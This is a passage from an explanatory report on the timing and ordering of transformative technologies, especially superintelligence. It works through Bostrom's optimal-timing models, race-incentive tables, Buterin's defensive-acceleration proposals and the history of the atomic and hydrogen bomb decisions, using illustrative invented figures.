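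Protecting one group can also endanger another. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, gives the examples of SUVs, which shift danger onto people in smaller cars, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land.

### Superintelligence before or after nanotechnology

Bostrom's own example was advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom and might allow small groups to make destructive machines that copy themselves. He thought superintelligence should come first because it could help design defences against nanotechnology soon after the first dangerous machines became possible, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whichever came first.

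Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and AI a 20 percent risk, and that safe AI would cut the nanotechnology risk to 1 percent. The total risks are

nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent

AI first: 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 20.8 percent

AI first is safer even though AI is the more dangerous technology, because only AI makes the other one safer.

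The calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous in both orders, but if nanotechnology comes first, AI arrives later and researchers have more time to make it safe. Developing nanotechnology first is safer if the delay brings the AI risk below 12 percent. If safety research lowered that risk by 5 percent of its current value each year, a delay of about ten years would be enough.

Waiting for AI has its own dangers, however. Suppose the world also faces a 0.5 percent yearly risk of some other catastrophe that safe AI would prevent. With the same rate of safety progress, developing nanotechnology first would carry a total risk of at least 24 percent no matter how long AI took to follow, so developing AI first would always be safer.

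The answer also depends on how well AI would protect people. Sandberg notes that even a superintelligence might be unable to handle some dangers, and that its existence could create new ones. If safe AI cut the nanotechnology risk only to 8 percent, the total risk of developing AI first would be 26.4 percent. Developing nanotechnology first would then be safer if the later AI risk fell below about 18 percent.

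### When one technology brings another

The example treats the two technologies as separate, but progress on one may bring the other closer. For instance, better nanotechnology might lead to much faster chips, which would make AI arrive sooner. Attempts to change the order in which the technologies arrive can fail because of such links.

Bostrom discussed a coupling in his 2014 book when he asked whether brain emulation should come before designed AI. Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *Superintelligence 27* summarises three possible advantages of developing emulation first and his doubts about them.

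- People understand human behaviour better than that of an unfamiliar AI. But they know less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy good enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve them, and human values are often not very nice.
- Takeoff might be slower. The reasons for expecting this are unclear, and a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several competing powers will emerge, which Bostrom considered dangerous.

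Brain emulation and AI are coupled because researchers who study the brain to copy it may first learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. Bostrom thought this would probably be bad. Trying to develop brain emulation first might therefore produce a worse kind of AI instead.

Even if emulation succeeded, there would still be a second transition, from emulations to designed AI, though it might be easier to manage. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. The leading group in emulation might also be further ahead of its rivals, and could develop AI with less interference from them. Bostrom thought emulation probably made the first transition less dangerous, but he was unsure whether it still helped once he counted the second.

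Suppose that designed AI carries a 20 percent risk if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a 5 percent risk and the later transition to designed AI carries 12 percent, for a total of 16.4 percent. If work on emulation leads to neuromorphic AI instead, the risk is 30 percent. Promoting emulation is then safer only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is below about 26 percent. A funder would have to estimate that chance before starting, because the research would be hard to take back.

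The case for promoting emulation is also stronger if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since a modest push could then change the order. But AI has advanced so much faster than brain emulation since 2014 that putting emulation first would now require a very long halt in AI development.

### Order and the incentive to race

The order in which technologies arrive also affects how developers behave. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is possible only if the shared loss from accelerating exceeds the gain from accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Here A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, and x is the slower country's chance of coming first. The table starts from the earlier example, in which A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3.

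| What arrives before AGI | A − B | x | Gain | Shared cost | Can restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 60 | 0.3 | 12 | 10 | no |
| Defences that protect the loser | 40 | 0.3 | 8 | 10 | yes |
| Defences that also halve the shared danger | 40 | 0.3 | 8 | 5 | no |
| Defences that protect the loser, plus tools that speed up research | 40 | 0.2 | 12 | 10 | no |

If a country could protect itself from a rival that has AGI, it would have less to fear from coming second and less to gain from racing. But in the third row, the defences also make an accident less harmful, which removes part of the reason for restraint. In the last row, research tools let a country that accelerates pull further ahead, which cancels the effect of the defences.

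Verification tools affect racing by letting each side see what the other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a 6 percent yearly hazard, inspection tools that cut the lag in seeing a rival's actions from three years to one would make pacing an equilibrium. The tools would have to arrive early, because firms whose technology is already far ahead of safety prefer to keep racing.

Sandberg's comparison of chemical and biological weapons suggests that verification matters. Treaties ban both, but only the chemical weapons ban has an organisation to enforce it, and he considers it fairly effective. The ban on biological weapons depends on a strong taboo and general political agreement, and he thinks the danger may be growing. The two kinds of weapon differ in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

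### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants protective technology to be developed first, without concentrating power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right one. His proposal, d/acc, combines defensive acceleration with decentralisation and democracy.

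In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives a political reason for this combination. He expects easy attack to lead to either continual conflict or a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power, whereas easy defence lets people protect themselves and helps free societies do better. He therefore rejects defences that depend on trusting whoever is in charge, even a well-meaning government or AI company.

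His examples cover biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and include vaccines with openly published designs, cleaner indoor air, and cryptographic proofs of identity that reveal nothing else about a person. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had started a programme inspired by his first essay.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months without compulsion. Air filters are already common, and about 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number, and the 60 percent who take precautions cut their own transmission by two-thirds, each case leads to

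3 × 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.9

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the same precautions would leave 1.8 new cases per infection, and it would grow. The filters have to be in place before the virus appears, which is why the order matters.

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology. In reply, he proposed making the users, providers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes. He also suggested extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

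If liability were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies each sign a weekly authorisation. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and that having the mechanism ready would do developers little harm until somebody used it.

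This reply is a concession that defence alone may be too slow. It also brings back the overhang problem, because ending the pause would multiply available computing power by 10 to 100 unless the signatories restored it gradually.

In late 2026, Buterin opposed "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead over less trusted ones and then press for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he argued that a closed race could deepen mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists his alternatives, including open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight. Open access is the most debatable of these, because it gives attackers the same models as defenders.

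### Speeding up protective AI tools

Some of the most useful defences may be AI systems. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up the development of three groups of them. The first would help people foresee problems, for example through better forecasts and fact-checking. The second would help rivals reach and keep agreements, by finding terms acceptable to all sides or by inspecting weapons sites without revealing secrets. The third would address particular dangers through work such as automating alignment research or detecting new pathogens.

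Forethought doubts that anyone could bring such a tool forward by decades, since companies will build most of the profitable tools soon after they become possible. But a few months could be enough to change which technology arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and a tool that protects against it in month 27. Bringing the tool forward by four months puts it first and removes the unprotected period. If the tool were due in month 60, the same effort would still leave people unprotected for 32 months.

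Developers could gain those months by preparing before AI models are good enough for the task. They could collect training data and write performance tests, so that a tool works as soon as a suitable model appears. They could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for the tool and make sure that its intended users trust it, because even an effective treaty inspector is of little use if no government will admit it.

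Work on the useful AI tools in this proposal may also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, expect this effect to be very small for negotiation tools but larger for tools that automate research, because methods from one field can spread to another. In Gan's scenario, a month of delay at full speed removes 0.083 of cumulative hazard. At that rate, a tool that shortened takeoff by a week would add about 0.02, so it would have to remove more than that to be worth building.

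Forethought also warns that tools for coordination could help a small group to seize and keep power. Tools that make commitments binding could be used for extortion, or could lock in important choices before people know enough to make them well.

### Whether anyone can foresee or control the order

People often misjudge what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

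Sandberg replies that prediction is easier in some cases than in others. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could foresee how destructive a nuclear bomb would be long before anyone built one. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually, because people can see what the weaker versions do, or when it is adopted slowly, as cars were. People may also be able to recover from a mistake. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) concludes that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

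A harder problem is that defence and attack often share methods. A program that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it, and vaccine research may involve making a virus more dangerous. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps both sides equally, unless responsible countries get it first.

The order in which people gain access can matter as much as the order of invention. Suppose a program finds a flaw that a company needs 30 days to repair and a criminal needs 10 days to exploit. If both get the program on the same day, the company is exposed for 20 days. If the company gets it 20 days earlier, the exposure disappears. A head start does not help if the defender cannot make repairs, as with old medical equipment that no longer receives updates.

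Sandberg's review of past bans shows that slowing a technology down is sometimes possible, which counters the objection that nobody controls the order in which technologies arrive. The completion conjecture, that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability, leaves that order open. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it or when one authority can enforce the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. A ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, but the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because software is easy to copy.

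Speeding up a protective technology is usually easier than stopping a dangerous one, because it does not require everybody to agree. If 20 independent funders each have a 20 percent chance of recognising a useful project, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 99 percent. The same arithmetic makes dangerous technologies hard to stop. If 20 independent laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 percent.

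Solar power shows that sustained support can work. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Early support helped start this process while solar power was still too expensive to compete. Governments can also redirect research money towards protective technologies, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed.

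Extra money can still be wasted. If companies would have developed a tool anyway, public funding may merely replace private investment. A tool built around one generation of AI models may be obsolete when the next appears. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore favour tools that the market neglects and investments that are likely to last, such as good datasets.

### Judging a proposed reordering

Suppose a government is considering a grant for software that screens orders for custom-made DNA. Simple screening compares each order with a list of known pathogens, so it can miss a new one. AI that can help design a new pathogen is due in month 24. Better screening is due in month 36, or month 26 with the grant. The calculation below uses invented figures to show what the government should check.

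1. Compare the risk in the two cases. If the AI adds a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe for each month without better screening, 12 unprotected months add about 2.4 percent and 2 months add 0.4 percent. The grant appears to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points.
2. Use the date when people will actually rely on the technology. If DNA companies take six months to install the software, the risk with the grant is 1.6 percent. The risk without it also rises, to 3.6 percent, unless the companies would have prepared during the longer wait.
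3. Look for a way around the defence. If one company in ten does not screen its orders, a determined attacker will use that company, and most of the benefit disappears. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench create the same problem.
4. Check for couplings. Software that recognises dangerous new sequences might also help somebody to design them. If there is a 10 percent chance that it leaks and brings the dangerous capability forward by six months, the expected cost is about 0.12 percentage points.
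5. Predict how developers will react. An AI company might release its biology model sooner because it expects the screening to catch any misuse. A release ten months earlier would cancel the whole benefit of the grant.
6. Subtract what would have happened anyway. If private customers would have paid for the software by month 30, the grant brings it forward by only four months and reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points.
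7. Compare the grant with a delay. Holding back the AI for two months would close the gap that remains with the grant, but without the grant it would take twelve. A company might agree to two months much more readily than to twelve, so the grant could also make a delay easier to negotiate.

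## Weighing what waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and medicine developed with advanced AI might have saved some of those who die during even a short delay. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will still accept a much longer wait than someone who considers only people now alive.

### If future people count equally

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

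Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this reasoning seems to favour going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades. Suppose the future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total value, which is the same as the expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction. Reducing that risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a wait of ten million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

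The argument assumes that welfare adds up across people and that a distant life counts as much as a present one, although Bostrom thought some discounting would not change the result. It also leaves out state risk, which would rule out a wait of millions of years even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. If none of them would live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put a loss of that size in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important, but not more important than everything else. If some of them could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they would have reason to want speed as well as safety, because a late success might come after their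 deaths.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the best date on the person-affecting view. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching gives more expected years when

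(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk, people could expect 140 years on average, though nine times in ten they would get none.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and even a small chance of lives that long greatly raises the highest acceptable risk. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, that risk would be 33 percent. If those who launch the technology think there is a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the highest acceptable risk is 79 percent.

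### Waiting for safety research

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die before the launch, and each loses a 50 percent chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is better. If the risk is 10 percent, waiting a year gains only 1 point and loses more than 2, so launching is better.

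Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

For a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. The table gives the best wait for several starting risks.

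| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

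The paper reports a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but its formula gives 31.4 years. As in the earlier calculation of risk to humanity, waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast.

The best wait is longer when success brings fewer years of life. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months if success brings 1,400 years of life, but almost 11 years if it brings only 60. If success has a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of bringing 60, the best wait is about 2.6 years.

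### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three considerations one at a time. The first is discounting, which means caring less about years of life further in the future. At his medium rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. This cuts the value of the long life after a success from 35 times that of an ordinary remaining life to 1.8 times, so people have less reason to gamble for it.

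The second is quality of life. If life after a success is twice as good as life today, success is worth twice as much and waiting becomes less attractive. The third is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a person's years to the power 0.74, so that twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much. Such a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning to accept the bet.

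Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The second column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The other columns give the best length of time to wait before launching.

| Assumptions | Highest risk, now or never | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
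|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The additions change the best wait by only a few years when safety research is reasonably fast, but they can change it by decades when research is slow. Bostrom's conclusion that most delays should be modest therefore depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

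A better prize shortens the wait only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, no quality of life would justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34 percent. Waiting a little longer improves the chance of getting the prize at all, and that improvement matters more when the prize is better.

Even with all three additions, the model's best launch time still carries a great deal of danger. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 21 percent.

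### Developing quickly, then pausing

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. But Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He calls the time before that point Phase 1 and any wait after it Phase 2.

In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and the risk falls by 5 percent a year. In Phase 2, it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on. A risk that starts at 50 percent is down to 39 percent when the system is ready, 27 percent after the first 0.3 years of Phase 2 and 20 percent after another year. The risk then falls too slowly to justify more waiting, so the best pause is 1.3 years. In the same scenario,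 the best pause ranges from about 4 months for a starting risk of 5 percent to 5 years for one of 95 percent.

If decision-makers could also shorten Phase 1, in the model they would skip it entirely at a starting risk of 50 percent. They would still pause for 1.3 years, and would launch five years earlier at a risk of 26 percent instead of 20. At a starting risk of 80 percent, they would not shorten Phase 1 at all. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should develop the technology quickly and then be ready to pause before launching it.

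The case for hurrying through Phase 1 rests on the assumption that the only loss is the safety research that would have happened in the time saved. In a race, a developer that hurries might also lose the lead it needs for the later pause.

The best length for the pause also depends on how likely people are to die during it. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause is 2.2 years if death rates stay the same. It is 1.3 years if they double when Phase 2 begins, and 7.4 years if medicine has by then made people as safe as a successful launch would. Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent lengthens the 7.4-year pause to 22 years. Treatments for ageing that do not need superintelligence would therefore be a strong reason to wait. Some readers complained that Bostrom models such treatments without estimating how likely they are.

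Developers can use test results, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to launch. In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. In the five-year scenario, developers who respond to the results launch after an average of 3.2 years instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers stop waiting once the results are good. Neither benefit appears if developers ignore the tests.

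### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom does not treat his best dates as policy recommendations, because nobody controls the date and trying to change it has other effects. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is useless, so that they refuse to pause when it would help. A national pause may move the work to less careful countries, and one that exempts the armed forces may move the work from companies to secret military projects. A pause may also create an overhang, or outlast its purpose and become a permanent ban. Enforcing it worldwide might require a level of surveillance that a later government could abuse.

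He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of these dangers. An international ban with good inspections would leave fewer places for the work to continue, which would also make the ban more likely to become permanent. As a middle option, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if they were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close.

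The list gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Many of the dangers also depend on how the pause is designed. An agreement that covers military projects and includes inspections avoids several of them.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his argument about consent does not depend on the figure. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, and he notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

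In a LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that a patient's own wishes should decide whether a risky operation goes ahead. Bostrom replied that one can study an operation's trade-offs and still leave the decision to the patient. He also wrote that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated view and does not consider it correct on its own. This answers the charge that he ignores other values, but it still doesn't make any of his dates the best one overall.

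A different critic compared the first model with a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Under the plan, people would live an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the present 40, so it counts as an improvement under the model, though most people would find it horrifying. For anyone who cares about humanity's future, a 97 percent chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have descendants.

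Bostrom answered that the first model shows only what raises life expectancy and leaves out how fairly the years are shared and whether extra years lose value. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. The critic replied, with some force, that the later models have the same problem with smaller percentages. Allowing for risk aversion without discounting lowers the cutoff only from 97 to about 93 percent, and a launch at a 21 percent risk has about the same expected death toll as a plan to kill one person in five.

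Concern for one's children could also change the best launch date. Bostrom accepts that an old person who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for a grandchild's sake. But young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. His reasoning covers only living relatives, and a parent who hopes for grandchildren has a further reason for caution.

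Many people also want humanity to survive for its own sake. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that if earlier generations had followed the person-affecting view, they would have bet everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka agreed that people give future generations less weight but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

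Even modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people who care only about their own years of life would launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent, and could expect to live 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 percent.

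Some commenters raised the possibility of outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's models leave these out. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the cutoff in the first model would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

### Growth, learning and irreversible damage

Delay postpones other benefits besides longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

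An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 6 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Society runs it for T years and then stops, keeping the wealth it has gained. If u is the value of life at the level of consumption c reached by then, the plan is worth

e^(−0.01T) × u(c)

Suppose u is 4 at today's consumption, and let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to u, so that u is 4 + ln c, society should run the AI for 33 years. People would face a 28 percent total risk of extinction and, if they survived, end up more than seven times as rich. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that u is 5 − 1/c, society should stop after less than 6 years, with a total risk of about 5 percent and people 40 percent richer.

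Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because they would gain years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI cures diseases than if it only makes goods cheaper.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), whose work Gan cites, study how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the technology's possible harms. The answer depends on whether the damage can be undone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year but has a 10 percent chance of a flaw, which a year of research would reveal. If the flaw causes permanent damage worth 200, adopting the technology immediately gains at most 10 over waiting a year but brings an average loss of 20, so waiting is better. If people could repair the damage, and the flaw led to a loss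 of only 30, the average loss would be 3, and adopting now would be better.

The case for waiting can be stronger for a more productive technology if it also does more damage. If the technology in this example were twice as productive and did twice the permanent damage, a year's benefit would be 20 and the average damage 40, so the net gain from waiting would rise from 10 to 20.

Gan estimates how much value an AI laboratory's customers would lose from a delay. In his scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the path, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Under one such policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and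 customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is more productive, a different version of the policy reduces that loss to about 4 percent. These losses look small beside the reduction in risk, but they leave out the deaths that better medicine might have prevented.

### Whose date is best

Parties who agree about the danger can still prefer different dates, as the earlier example of a government facing war showed, and Bostrom's formula gives the size of the difference. Here, m₀ is the yearly rate at which a party loses its chance to benefit while it waits. This is the risk of extinction from another cause for humanity, the risk of dying for a person, and the chance that a rival wins for a developer that cares only about the profits of being first. The table assumes a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and sets m₁ to zero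 for humanity and the developer. The yearly losses for those two are invented.

| Whose benefit counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, present and future | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 13% | 12.7 years |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 48% | 4 months |
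| A developer that wants to be first | 25% | 70% | none |

Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so the best launch date is earlier if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off. Some hold that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life. On that view the best date is later, because the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view for a world in which medicine could restore old people's health.

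Decision-makers may also have shorter time horizons than the people they represent. *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong commentary, points out that many Western politicians are old and would have an extra incentive to rush. A young politician who expects to leave office in four years could have a similar incentive if a successor would otherwise get the credit for a successful launch.

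Self-interest can also favour waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a purely self-interested country does best by pausing once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The developer in the table would also wait if the risk were above 70 percent.

The developer hurries almost entirely because rivals might overtake it. If a common rule removed that danger, its only reason to hurry would be the chance that its owners die first. With that chance at 2.5 percent a year, its best wait would rise from zero to about nine years. This is close to the best wait for the average person now alive, but almost thirty years shorter than the best wait for humanity.

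## What developers did when the finish looked near

A developer that hurries only because a rival might overtake it should slow down when the rival drops out. In late 1944, the leaders of the American atomic bomb project learned that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the project continued at full speed.

### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Many of the physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb were refugees who knew how capable their former colleagues were. Allied intelligence had little idea how far the German work had progressed, so the project's leaders had to assume that Germany might be ahead. In fact, German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale.

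Fear of a German bomb affected some precautions more than others. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, his colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Later that year, a strike delayed construction of a building outside Chicago, so Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal.

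In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned from them that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he heard that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him. He later recalled that colleagues who stayed most often mentioned scientific curiosity, while others hoped to shorten the war with Japan. Officials also had to justify the cost. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching 2 billion dollars and that failure would bring severe criticism.

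The American bomb project was no longer a race with Germany, but it did not slow down. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Bethe testified that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only after the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Some scientists objected earlier. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, mentions the Franck Report, which advised against dropping the bomb, but finds no sign that anyone with authority to decide agonised over it.

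### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and they took four years and six weeks. Even so, almost everybody in Washington reacted as if the test were a great surprise, according to York (1975) in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which competed with Los Alamos to design hydrogen bombs. Teller and several officials then called for an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb up to 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

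The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met that October under J. Robert Oppenheimer. It estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon.

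The six argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms of the RAND model, they saw little disadvantage in coming second, which removes most of the reason to race. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The committee still recommended making atomic bombs for battlefield use and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

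President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Arms Control Wonk (2011) attributes the decision to doubts that Stalin would show similar restraint. It quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who reluctantly supported the bomb: "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race". An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative. Nobody therefore knows whether mutual restraint was possible.

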